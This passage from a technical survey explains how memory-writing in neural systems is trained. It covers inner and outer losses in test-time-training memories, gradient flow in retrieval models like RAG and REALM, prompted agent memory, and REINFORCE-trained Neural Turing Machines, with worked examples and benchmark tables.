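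Rae and colleagues also found that performance unexpectedly got much worse when they cut the learning rate to nearly zero during training. Training ran through long articles in order, and gradient descent had been using the weights as a memory by storing information about the current article in them.

### An inner loss that writes and an outer loss that trains the writing

Several later systems do this on purpose. During use, they write to memory by taking gradient steps on an inner loss computed from the current text. These steps change only a designated memory, such as a small network or a few vectors. Training can adjust the memory's starting point or update rule using an outer loss computed after a later read. Computing the exact gradient for this adjustment requires differentiating the outer loss through the inner steps.

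Let the memory be one number m, starting at m₀ = 0. The input is x = 2, and the inner loss is ½(m − w·x)² with w = 1, so w determines what the memory should hold. One inner step of size a = 0.5 gives

m₁ = m₀ − a(m₀ − w·x) = 1

The reader multiplies m₁ by 1.5 and outputs 1.5. The target is 3, so the outer loss is 1.125 and its derivative with respect to m₁ is −2.25. Backpropagating through the inner step gives derivatives of −1.125 for the starting point m₀, −4.5 for the step size and −2.25 for w. Training can now adjust all three so that the next write serves the reader better. If the software treats the inner gradient as a constant, the derivative for w becomes 0 and the derivative for m₀ becomes −2.25, because the correction inside the step no longer counts. The write still happens, but training on the outer loss can't change what the write aims at.

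In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) use a small neural network M as the memory. Each token supplies a key and a value, and the inner loss ℓ is the error in recalling the value from the key. Leaving out the forgetting factor that they add later, the update is

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ, where Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni call the gradient "surprise", since it is large when the input differs from what the memory predicts. After a big surprise the gradient can become tiny, so a memory that relied on it alone would miss important material that follows. The momentum term ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ keeps updating the memory for a while after the surprise. The coefficients ηₜ and θₜ depend on the input through learned weights, which are trained by backpropagating the outer loss through the memory updates. They report that Titans scale to contexts of more than two million tokens, although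 *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unspecified.

*ATLAS* (2025) repeats the concern that an event can be worth remembering without staying surprising, and measures surprise over a window of tokens instead of one. In *Memory Caching*, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of the inner problem in this family as fitting the new value to its key while staying close to the previous memory state. The closeness term protects old content, but only the outer loss can provide information about which old content a later query will need.

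*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses next-token prediction on the context as its inner loss. The outer loss is of the same kind and differs mainly in timing. An inner step improves prediction of the text just read, while the outer loss trains the starting weights so that these steps help predict the text still to come. The method takes the same time per token at any context length and runs 2.7 times faster than full attention at 128,000 tokens.

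*Gated Differentiable Working Memory* has no outer training. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) add small adapters to a pretrained model, start them at zero for every document and train them on next-token prediction. They explain that this objective stands in for the task loss, which is unknown during use. A hand-designed controller chooses which parts of the document get the most gradient steps.

| System | Inner loss | What the outer loss trains |
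|---|---|---|
| Titans | Recalling a value from its key | The update rule and the rest of the model |
| End-to-end test-time training | Predicting the next token | Starting weights |
| GradMem | Reconstructing the context | Starting memory and the model's weights |
| Gated Differentiable Working Memory | Predicting the next token | Nothing |

### What the outer loss contributes

*GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) is the best system for studying the outer loss, because its developers removed part of that loss. It stores a text in a few vectors placed before the model's input. The inner loss is the model's error in reproducing the text, token by token, with those vectors as a prefix. After one to five gradient steps on the vectors, the model must answer a question without seeing the text again. The outer loss is the error in that answer, and its gradient is backpropagated through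 every inner step.

In the main test, the text is a list of random two-character keys and values, and the question is which value belongs to one of the keys. All the methods below have eight memory vectors. The forward-pass baseline is a Recurrent Memory Transformer, also trained on the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Writing method | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs | 96 pairs |
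|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 100 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 12.9 |
| GradMem, one step | 99.7 | 96.3 | 86.9 | 32.6 |
| GradMem, five steps | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 88.4 |
| GradMem, one step, no second-order gradient | 12.9 | 3.0 | – | – |

The last row shows the results when the inner gradient is treated as a constant, as in the one-number example. The system still writes by gradient descent and learns a starting memory from the outer loss, but accuracy on eight pairs falls from 99.7 to 12.9 percent. A few steps of reconstruction helped only after training had shaped the model to benefit from them.

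Kuratov and colleagues also found that the memory reproduced values better than keys, although the inner loss weights them equally. The outer loss may have caused this, since the questions supply the key and require only the value. Another possible reason is that, during reconstruction, the model receives each key just before it has to produce the value, whereas predicting the next key requires remembering the order of the list.

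GradMem's gains on ordinary language were uneven. With more inner steps, it answered 54.9 percent of questions about single sentences, against 42.6 percent for the forward-pass writer, but the two tied at predicting Wikipedia text. Kuratov and colleagues note that reconstruction is unlikely to be the best objective for every task.

### Old facts in a shared table

GradMem starts a fresh memory for each text. A lasting memory has to store new facts without losing old ones, and writing to it by gradient descent can fail badly. Wu (2026) tested this in *Delta N-gram* with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model and a table of vectors. The model looks up rows by the last two or three tokens, so similarly worded facts share rows.

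One method updated the table with ten gradient steps for each new piece of evidence. The other used a small network that computed new row values in a forward pass. Wu had trained this network on 2,000 practice episodes, backpropagating the loss on later answers through the whole chain of writes. Each of the 16 tests consisted of writing one fact and then a second.

| Method | First fact, right away | First fact, after the second write | Second fact |
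|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forward writer | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gradient steps, learning rate 0.01 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Gradient steps, learning rate 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Both facts in the prompt | 16 | 16 | 14 |

The model answers 2 of the 16 questions correctly even with an empty table, so nothing measurable remained of the first facts at the lower learning rate.

For example, suppose the answer about fact A is the sum of a shared row s and a private row a, and the answer about fact B is the sum of s and a private row b. All rows start at 0, and the correct answers are 1 for A and −1 for B. Gradient descent on A spreads the correction evenly, so s = 0.5 and a = 0.5. Gradient descent on B then has to change s + b from 0.5 to −1, which leaves s at −0.25 and b at −0.75. B is now right, but A gives 0.25, an error that the loss on B doesn't penalize because it has no term for A. A writer trained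 on questions about A asked after B is written can learn to leave s unchanged and store each fact in its private row.

In GradMem's test, both writers had learned from later answers, and the gradient writer won easily. In Wu's test, only the forward writer had learned from them, so the result doesn't show that forward writing is better than gradient writing. Training the writing procedure on a later loss may matter most, which would reconcile the two experiments, but nobody has tested this by running GradMem's kind of outer training on this table.

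The trained writer also had limits. Accuracy stayed at 2 of 16 when questions paraphrased the form used in training. In chains of sixteen writes, the model answered 46 of 64 questions correctly right after the relevant write, but only 19 at the end of the chain. The training episodes had not prepared it for chains that long.

### A door code among 250 numbers

Local and later objectives can conflict only when memory has to leave something out, because a memory large enough to reproduce everything also keeps the detail needed later. Suppose a document contains 250 random four-digit numbers, one of which is the code for a door the agent will reach much later, and memory has room for 25.

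Each number takes about 9.2 nats to reconstruct (the natural logarithm of 10,000). Storing any 25 of the 250 numbers therefore lowers the reconstruction loss by the same 230 nats, and a choice made without regard to the door includes the code one time in ten. Surprise can't distinguish the code from the other numbers because all of them are equally hard to predict. Attention reconstruction could do worse than chance, since nothing attends to the code until the agent reaches the door. An outer loss solves the problem easily if the training episodes contain doors, because the system can learn to give one slot to any number described as a door code.

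Images raise the same difficulty. MERLIN's image loss sums errors over 64 × 64 pixels in three colors. A key that covers four by four pixels accounts for 0.4 percent of those terms, regardless of how much it matters to the task. The return term can make up for this only if the key predicts a reward that comes soon enough not to be heavily discounted. The objects in the T-maze presumably filled enough of the image for reconstruction to preserve them.

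Mei and colleagues documented a failure of this type. Their controller scores each chunk of a document by how much the predicted probability of its tokens changes when the model sees the whole preceding text instead of only the last 512 tokens. High-scoring chunks get more gradient steps. This works well when the answer is in one place. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, halving the chunk size from 1,024 to 512 tokens lowered the model's score from 25.8 to 10.0. Each fragment of the evidence looked unimportant by itself and became useful only when a question connected it to the others. In a separate test, removing the rule that every chunk gets at least one step lowered the score from 27.0 to 15.0.

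An outer loss can also be a proxy for the real objective. After the small prototype, Wu trained a writer for a much larger model on raw text, using the prediction of later passages as the loss. Gradients flowed through the memory, and the writes helped the model predict later news reports about the same events. But when the writer stored 5,000 examples of each of seven word-inflection tasks, the number of correct answers fell by 12 out of 448. Gradient updates to the same kind of table, computed directly from the correct answers, had left the model with 255 right at the end of the sequence, against 125 for the forward writer. The gradient updates lost 7.3 percentage points on earlier tasks along the way, while the forward writer lost only 0.3, mostly because it had learned so little.

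## Retrieval stores that no gradient crosses

A local objective can train the component that writes to memory. But many memories hold text that people wrote before the system existed, so there is no such component to train. Language models use this text through retrieval, which takes four steps.

The designers first split the content into items. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A document encoder network then turns each passage into a vector, and an index arranges the vectors for fast search. When a question arrives, a query encoder turns it into a vector too, and the search returns the few passages whose vectors match it best. The language model reads those passages with the question and writes its answer.

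This search passes back no gradient by itself, because it makes a hard selection over precomputed vectors. The text also did not come from a trainable network.

A write to such a store, however, includes both the content and the vector that lets a search find it. Later losses can train the vector even when no gradient reaches the content, and systems differ in how much of the search they train. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built the nearest-neighbor language model (kNN-LM) by adding a searchable store to a trained language model, without further training. Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, trained a transformer to search its own earlier keys and values. Lewis and colleagues' retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) trains the query encoder, and Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, also trained the document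 encoder.

| System | Stored item | What a later loss trains | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | Vector for a context, plus the next word | Nothing | The store and the language model |
| Memorizing Transformers | Key and value of an earlier token | The reader | Keys and values already stored |
| RAG | Passage and its vector | Query encoder and reader | Passages, vectors and document encoder |
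| REALM, pretraining | Passage and its vector | Query encoder, document encoder and reader | Passages, and the index between refreshes |
| REALM, fine-tuning | Passage and its vector | Query encoder and reader | Passages, vectors and document encoder |

### A store built in one pass

Khandelwal and colleagues ran a language model with 247 million parameters once over its training text. At every position, they stored the model's representation of the preceding words as a key and the next word as its value. To predict a word in a new text, their kNN-LM finds the 1,024 nearest keys and turns their values into a probability distribution, giving closer keys more weight. It then mixes this distribution with the model's own prediction. For example, if the right word has a probability of 0.1 under the model and 0.8 under the retrieved distribution, and the retrieved distribution has a weight of 0.25,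 the combined probability is 0.275.

Adding the store lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and given a store built from 3 billion tokens scored 13.73, while the same architecture trained on all 3 billion without a store scored 15.17. The store was a weaker substitute for training on unfamiliar text. Adding a store of books to a Wikipedia model lowered its perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, but a model trained on books scored 11.89.

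No loss computed after retrieval adjusted these keys. They work because a model that predicts the next word has to represent similar contexts in similar ways, and search relies on this similarity. Retrieval performance influenced the store only through the designers, who tried six internal states as keys and kept the one with the lowest perplexity on held-out text, 16.06. The others gave between 16.76 and 17.14. Some of the benefit may not come from memory. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's internal representations recovered 55 percent of the gain without any retrieval.

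### Keys from an older version of the model

A Memorizing Transformer reads a long document in pieces of 512 tokens, one per training step. After each step, it adds the keys and values from one layer to an external memory. For each token, that layer retrieves the 32 best matches from the memory and attends to them as well as to the nearby text. Wu, Rabe and colleagues pass no gradient into the memory, because that would require recomputing every stored key and value with the current weights at each step.

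Reusing old keys makes large memories practical, but the keys become stale. In a memory of 65,000 tokens, the oldest keys date from about 128 training steps earlier. The weights that produce the queries have changed since then, so a query that would match a freshly computed key may miss the stored one. Wu, Rabe and colleagues scale all keys and queries to a standard size, which stops old keys from being systematically larger or smaller than new ones but can't correct their direction. They suspect staleness is why training from scratch with a large memory sometimes worked worse than training with a memory of 8,192 tokens and enlarging it afterward.

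The table gives perplexities for models that keep no other cache.

| Nearby text | External memory | Math papers | Books | Web pages | Code | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | None | 3.29 | 13.71 | 17.20 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| 2,048 | None | 2.69 | 12.37 | 14.81 | 2.22 | 2.39 |
| 512 | 1,536 | 2.61 | 12.50 | 14.97 | 2.20 | 2.33 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 2.49 | 12.29 | 14.42 | 2.09 | 2.19 |

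A model with 512 tokens of nearby text and a memory of 1,536 tokens performs about as well as one with 2,048 tokens of nearby text, even though only one layer of the memory model sees the older text and no gradient reaches it. In the 2,048-token model, every layer can use all the text and gradients pass through all of it. Wu, Rabe and colleagues conclude that "having a differentiable memory is not as important as one might suspect".

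The comparison favors the memory somewhat. Without a cache, each piece starts with no earlier context, so a token in a 2,048-token piece can draw on about 1,000 earlier tokens on average. With a full memory, it can draw on nearly 1,800. The comparison also lacks a version with a differentiable memory of the same size, which would have isolated the effect of the gradient.

The writer is still trained, because the layer uses the same weights to compute keys for nearby text, and the gradient does flow through those keys. A loss up to 511 tokens later therefore trains the model to make keys, and the memory uses keys made the same way at distances of up to 262,000 tokens. When a billion-parameter model trained without external memory was given one, further training for 4 percent as long as the original run closed 85 percent of the gap to a model that had used the memory from the start. Writing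 also involves little selection, because the memory, like Transformer-XL's cache, stores every token.

### How a loss reaches the retrieval scores

Attention can average the values it finds, but a language model cannot read the average of two passages. RAG and REALM average the predictions instead. For a question x, a correct answer y and passages z,

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

Here p(z | x) is the retrieval probability, a softmax of the passages' scores, and p(y | z, x) is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer after reading z. The sum is a marginal likelihood: it adds up over all the passages the system might have used, without committing to one. Its logarithm changes smoothly with the scores, and Guu and colleagues show that its derivative with respect to the score of passage z is

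r(z) = [p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] · p(z | x)

This is positive for a passage that predicts the answer better than the weighted average and negative for one that predicts it worse. If the search returns passage A, which contains the answer, and passage B, which doesn't but has a higher score, it should be positive for A and negative for B.

| Passage | Score | Retrieval probability | Probability of the correct answer | r(z) |
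|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.457 |
| B | 0.405 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.457 |

The correct answer has a probability of 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.42. A step of size 1 along the derivative changes the scores to 0.457 and −0.052. Passage A's retrieval probability rises from 0.4 to 0.62, and the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.60. If the system had read only the top passage, the correct answer would have had a probability of 0.1, and a small change in the scores would not have changed that probability.

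Each score is the inner product of a query vector and a document vector, so the gradient reaches both. A gradient step would move A's vector toward the query vector, B's vector away from it, and the query vector toward A's and away from B's. Only the encoders that the designers leave trainable learn from this. Training can improve how the system finds a passage, but it doesn't change the passage's text.

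Summing over millions of passages would take too much computation, so RAG includes only the top 5 or 10, and REALM's pretraining only the top 8. A better passage outside that list gets no gradient, just as SAM's search passed no gradient to the rows it missed. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this shortcut because it biases the gradient. During training, its method uses a second retriever that sees the answer as well as the question, so it can propose passages that a search using only the question would miss. The method outperformed RAG on five datasets of questions and dialogues.

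### Fixed documents, trained queries

Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder and the reader but kept the document encoder and index fixed. They considered regular index updates computationally demanding and unnecessary for strong performance. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, training the query encoder instead of freezing the whole retriever raised the share of exactly correct answers from 37.8 to 43.5 percent in a version that can use a different passage for each token, and from 41.2 to 44.0 percent in one that uses the same passage throughout. The frozen retriever was already strong because earlier researchers had trained it on labeled question-and-passage pairs from the same dataset.

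Fixed content also has an advantage, since people can replace it without retraining anything. Lewis and colleagues tested RAG on 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. RAG correctly named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 Wikipedia index and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year did not match, accuracy was 12 percent or less.

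### Training the document encoder

Every update to a document encoder makes the whole index slightly stale. REALM handles this by training the model in one job while another re-encodes all 13 million passages in the background and replaces the index about every 500 steps. The search uses the old vectors only to choose passages. REALM then recomputes the chosen passages' vectors with the current weights, so the gradient of the reader's loss reaches the document encoder without passing through the index.

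Guu and colleagues pretrained REALM to fill in missing names and dates, then fine-tuned it on Natural Questions. The right-hand column shows how often the answer appeared in the first five passages before fine-tuning.

| Version | Exactly correct answers (%) | Answer in first five passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| REALM's retriever, earlier reader | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| Earlier retriever, REALM's reader | 35.3 | 13.9 |
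| Earlier retriever and reader | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| REALM, index refreshed 30 times less often | 28.7 | 15.1 |

Training the retriever on the reader's loss helped more than training the reader did. When refreshes were rare (last row), staleness lowered the final accuracy below that of a model with no REALM pretraining.

REALM's retriever includes both encoders, so these numbers combine the effects of the document and query encoders. In *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Sachan, Patwary and colleagues (2021) trained them separately and found that updating only the query encoder tended to help. When they also updated the document encoder, the answer appeared in the first five passages for 75 percent of questions, 8 points more than with the retriever that RAG started from. Much of that lead came from better preparation, since their retrievers had already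 reached about 72 percent before this stage.

Such training can fail to start. If the reader gives the answer the same probability whichever passage it reads, r(z) is zero for every passage. Guu and colleagues describe how the reader can learn to ignore a poor retriever's passages, after which the retriever gets no useful gradient. A similar problem left the Block-Recurrent Transformer's state vectors unused. REALM avoids it by first training the retriever on a local task, matching a sentence to the passage it came from.

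Many systems avoid rebuilding the index repeatedly as the encoder changes. REALM itself fixes the document encoder during fine-tuning. *Atlas*, a 2022 retrieval model unrelated to the ATLAS that measures surprise, offers the same option because re-encoding a large collection can take more computation than the fine-tuning justifies. *WeSearch* (2026) reports that engineers at WeChat rebuild the index only when they deploy a new version of the retrieval model.

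### Records written by a prompted model

An agent fills its store while it works, so the model that writes the stored text could be trained. Some researchers train such models with rewards, as in Memory-R1, and *RL-Index* (2026) uses rewards to train a model that adds text to documents before indexing. The memory systems in common use don't train either kind of model.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example. The system sends each new pair of messages to GPT-4o-mini with a summary of the conversation, ten recent messages and an instruction to extract the important facts. For each fact, a vector search finds the ten most similar records, and the language model chooses whether to add the fact, update a record, delete one or do nothing. Later, the system searches for matching records and adds them to the agent's prompt. Nothing in this process changes the weights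 of the language model or the encoder.

In *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a prompted model adds keywords, tags and a description to each piece of conversation and links the resulting note to related ones. It may also rewrite these fields in the related notes, which the paper calls memory evolution. New notes trigger this rewriting, which doesn't take into account whether the old notes ever helped answer a question.

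Such records are useful mainly because of pretraining. Language models learn from text that includes minutes, summaries and reminders, often written by people who had to rely on them later. A model can imitate this note-taking without feedback on its own notes. The prompt then directs this ability to a specific task, such as extracting facts about a user.

Both can be poor guides to what a particular agent will need. *MemoryTax* (2026) compares memory methods using GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. Only with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three, did Mem0 perform better than giving the model the whole conversation. A stronger model reading the memory also could not recover what a weaker model had left out when writing it. The test used a single conversation, but the second finding should hold in any system that discards the original text.

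### Developers as the feedback path

Developers change how these systems write to memory in response to later failures. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes one such revision. The developers found that updates sometimes erased key details, deletions removed facts that mattered later, and the extractor often left out the agent's own statements, such as that it had booked a flight. They rewrote the extraction step so that it only adds records and gives the agent's statements equal weight.

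The score on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, rose from 71.4 to 92.5. The developers improved the search at the same time, so the new writing rules account for only part of the gain. The clearest evidence for the rules comes from another benchmark, LongMemEval, where accuracy on questions about things the assistant said rose from 46.4 to 98.2 percent. Better search alone could not have found facts that the old extractor never stored.

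The developers are assigning credit by hand. The credit horizon can be long, because a LoCoMo conversation runs for up to 35 sessions and a question may concern the first. The credit assignment is also coarse, since the developers change a single set of instructions that governs every write and learn only from the failures they examine.

*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the work. It records which operations produced, changed and retrieved each piece of information, and a language model uses these records to find the earliest operation responsible for a wrong answer. A prompt optimizer then rewrites only the prompts used in that operation. Three rounds raised Mem0's LoCoMo score from 59.08 to 66.70 percent, whereas optimizing without the tracing lowered it to 44.73 percent. The tracing helped even though it was unreliable: with GPT-5.4, it found the exact faulty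 operation in only 38 percent of 160 failures that people had diagnosed. The method thus used later failures to adjust the memory writer's instructions, even after long delays, without changing any weights.

Better instructions do not fix every problem with consolidated memory. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model solved 18 of 19 test problems after consolidating all its experience at once, but 10 of 19 after revising its memory step by step with the same prompt. GPT-5.5 solved 39 of 50 puzzles without a memory and 34 after 400 rounds of consolidation. When a prompt optimizer was used to repair one such memory, the selected prompt included a warning against relying on it.

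Feedback on individual records is a finer alternative. *Leto* (2026) scores each record by how much it improves the agent's responses, and uses the scores to decide what to keep and retrieve. All the records retrieved for a response share its outcome, so a useless record can get credit for an improvement that came from a useful one. A record that the system never retrieves gets no feedback, like the passages outside RAG's top ten.

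## The RL-NTM: discrete head moves and continuous contents in one memory

RAG and REALM train their search by averaging predictions over several passages. A system can instead choose one memory location, observe the result and adjust the probability of making that choice again. *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) combines this approach with backpropagation in a single memory. Its model, the RL-NTM, learns where to move its heads using REINFORCE, the score-function estimate from the one-bit example, and learns what to write using backpropagation.

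The RL-NTM uses discrete head moves for speed. An NTM's smooth heads access every memory row at every step, while the RL-NTM's heads access only a few cells, however large the memory is.

### One objective, two training methods

The RL-NTM has an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. At each step, an LSTM controller receives the five cells around its position on the input tape, the five around its position on the memory tape, and its own previous actions, and produces five outputs.

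| Controller output | Possible values | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Move on the input tape | Back, stay, forward | REINFORCE |
| Move on the memory tape | Back, stay, forward | REINFORCE |
| Whether to output a symbol now | Yes, no | REINFORCE |
| New content for the current memory cell | A vector | Backpropagation |
| Prediction of the next output symbol | A probability for each symbol | Backpropagation |

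Write x for the input, a for the sequence of all moves and yes-or-no decisions in an episode, and yᵢ for the correct outputs. Training maximizes

J(θ) = Σₐ p(a; θ) · R(a; θ), where R(a; θ) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | a, x; θ)

This is the log-probability of the correct outputs, averaged over all the action sequences the controller might sample. The parameters θ affect both factors, so the gradient has two terms:

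∇J = Σₐ p(a; θ) · [∇R(a; θ) + R(a; θ) · ∇log p(a; θ)]

The term ∇R is the gradient through the predictions and the stored contents, with the sampled actions held fixed. The other term is the REINFORCE estimate for the actions. There are far too many action sequences to sum over, so training samples some of them. Schulman and colleagues show that ordinary backpropagation can compute both terms at once from a modified loss.

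Since a log-probability is never positive, the controller could avoid all penalties by never producing an output. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore force a prediction whenever the number of outputs still due equals the number of steps left.

### Storing symbols to reverse them

In the Reverse task, the machine must output a sequence of symbols backward. It can do this without the memory tape by moving to the end of the input and reading from right to left. ForwardReverse forbids backward moves on the input tape, so the machine has to store the symbols before it can output any of them.

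For the input A B C, the solution is to write A, B and C into three neighboring cells, then move back through the cells and output C, B and A. The first three steps bring no reward. The longest inputs had 15 symbols and the machine had 30 steps, so the first symbol had to stay in memory for almost the whole episode.

When the machine predicts A at step 6, the gradient of that prediction's log-probability flows back through the vector stored for A to the write at step 1. As with an untouched row in an NTM, the delay itself doesn't weaken this gradient. Gulcehre, Chandar and Bengio (2017), in *Memory Augmented Neural Networks with Wormhole Connections*, prove more generally that with discrete addressing and a reader that finds the right cell, the gradient through the memory need not vanish, however long the delay. But if the head never returns to A's cell, no gradient reaches the write through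 the memory.

The head move after step 1, by contrast, gets credit from the output at step 6 without any derivative through the steps between them. Suppose the head moves forward or stays with equal probability. If it stays, B overwrites A, and the machine has to guess A from the 40 possible symbols, with a log-probability of −3.69. If every symbol still in memory gets a probability of 0.9, the total reward is −0.32 after a forward move and −3.90 after staying. With the mean of −2.11 as the baseline, the gradient estimate for the logit of moving forward is +0.90 in both cases, so either outcome makes a forward move more likely.

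### Where the noise comes from

The reward also depends on every other action in the episode. Suppose each of the 15 symbols depends on one such move, and each move goes wrong half the time. The estimate for the first move is still +0.90 on average, but the other 14 moves add noise with a standard deviation of 0.90 · √14, about 3.7 times the signal. Averaging over 200 episodes, the batch size Zaremba and Sutskever used, reduces the noise to about a quarter of the signal.

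Longer episodes weaken the learning signal much more when the reward is all-or-nothing. *h1* (2025), which trains language models on chains of problems, derives a signal-to-noise ratio that falls roughly in proportion to the chance of getting the whole chain right. A 30-step episode of the RL-NTM contains 90 sampled decisions. If each is right 95 percent of the time, all 90 are right in 1 percent of episodes, compared with 21 percent for the 30 decisions of a 10-step episode. The RL-NTM gets partial credit for each symbol, so its signal should fall more slowly.

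Long delays make learning harder mainly because unrelated rewards arrive in the meantime. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) tested agents that had to look for a colored square, collect apples for 30 seconds and then choose the matching square. Agents that barely discounted later rewards learned to look for the square when the apples were worth nothing. They learned more slowly when a random number of apples were worth a point each, and their performance collapsed as the variance of the apple reward grew while its average stayed the same.

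Zaremba and Sutskever reduce the noise in three ways that leave the average gradient unchanged:

- **Counting only later rewards.** An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so they drop those rewards from its credit. This helps moves near the end of an episode, but not the early writes in ForwardReverse, where all the rewards come later.
- **A baseline for each step.** They subtract the reward still expected at that point in the episode. If an early mistake has already cost a symbol, the expected reward falls, and later moves don't get the blame.
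- **A learned baseline.** A separate LSTM predicts the expected reward after reading the whole input tape, so it can recognize an unusually hard example. Giving it this extra information is harmless because the machine doesn't need a baseline after training.

A good baseline can make a large difference when training with REINFORCE. Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, trained a related memory model, the D-NTM, to recognize handwritten digits from pixels presented one at a time in a shuffled order. Accuracy was 89.6 percent when the baseline was a moving average of past rewards, and 92.3 percent when it was predicted from each input. A version with continuous addressing reached 93.4 percent.

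### Success within 20,000 updates or not at all

Zaremba and Sutskever compared a plain LSTM controller with one built for these tasks. The second controller can copy a symbol directly from the input to memory and from memory to the output, so its LSTM doesn't have to hold the symbol in its own state.

| Task | Required output | Plain LSTM | Purpose-built controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The input | Solved | Solved |
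| DuplicatedInput | One of each symbol, from an input that repeats each three times | Solved | Solved |
| Reverse | The input backward | Failed | Solved |
| RepeatCopy | The input two or three times over | Failed | Solved |
| ForwardReverse | The input backward, reading forward only | Failed | Solved |

Even the purpose-built controller needed a curriculum of gradually longer inputs. Without one, it learned nothing beyond sequences of about five symbols. Training either solved a task within 20,000 updates or never did. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) also reports that solutions were found quickly or not at all. Training solved ForwardReverse in at least 80 percent of a handful of runs, but only after a long search for training settings.

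One likely reason is that each kind of learning depends on the other. Before the heads learn where to move, a stored vector may be read at any later step or never, which gives backpropagation little consistent signal. Correct head moves also earn no extra reward until the memory contents are useful. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem in a related system, where correct moves early in training seldom earn a reward because the symbol predictions are still wrong.

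The failures fit this explanation. When RepeatCopy allowed only forward moves on the input tape, the memory head moved at random, the machine did not use its memory, and training never recovered. The RL-NTM sorted reasonably well but relied heavily on the controller's internal state, and it failed at long addition. Zaremba and Sutskever concluded that differentiable addressing would probably give better results in the near term.

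The D-NTM allows a closer comparison because Gulcehre and colleagues trained it with both smooth and discrete heads. The table gives the average error on bAbI, the set of questions about short stories.

| Controller | Smooth heads | Discrete heads |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, three memory accesses per step | 24.2% | 21.8% |
| Feedforward | 12.8% | 68.3% |
| Feedforward, with a gradual change from smooth to discrete heads in training | – | 37.8% |

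With a recurrent controller, which has its own state, discrete heads did slightly better, perhaps because they retrieve single facts more precisely. A feedforward controller depends entirely on the external memory, and it mostly failed to learn to use that memory when trained with REINFORCE.

REINFORCE can train a network to sort, as Andrychowicz and Kurach (2016) showed in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*, using a memory arranged as a binary tree. Reaching any of 32 cells takes five left-or-right choices. A fixed rule also places the inputs in the cells at the start, which removes some of the hardest decisions. Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues later solved multi-digit addition with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, but their system had no memory tape and so did not have to learn where to store anything.

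### Smoothing a discrete choice

The straight-through and Gumbel-softmax estimates avoid much of REINFORCE's noise by using the derivative of the loss with respect to what the head reads, but their gradients are biased.

Suppose a head chooses between two cells containing 1 and 3, and the loss is half the squared distance from 2. Either choice gives a loss of ½, so the true gradient for the choice is 0. The straight-through estimate samples a cell but computes the gradient as if the head had read a weighted average of both. This pushes the head toward the cell it did not read. If the head chooses 3 with a probability of 0.8, the average estimate is 0.19, which pushes the probability toward one half. An equal average of the two cells would give zero loss, but the head can only read one cell. Bengio and colleagues note that the straight-through estimate has the right sign for a single layer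 of binary units, but this is not guaranteed through several layers.

The Gumbel-softmax makes the head read a mixture during training. It adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a temperature and applies a softmax. Its gradient is correct for this smoothed problem but biased for the discrete one. In the example, training could settle on the mixture that reads 2, and the model would then fail when the head has to choose one cell. According to *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021), lowering the temperature tends to reduce the bias and increase the variance. The straight-through version reads a single cell and uses the noisy mixture only to compute the gradient.

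| Estimate | What the head reads in training | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | One cell | None, if later rewards are not discounted |
| Straight-through | One cell | Treats the choice as a smooth average when computing the gradient |
| Gumbel-softmax | A mixture | Optimizes the mixture instead of the discrete choice |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | One cell | Uses the mixture's gradient for a discrete read |

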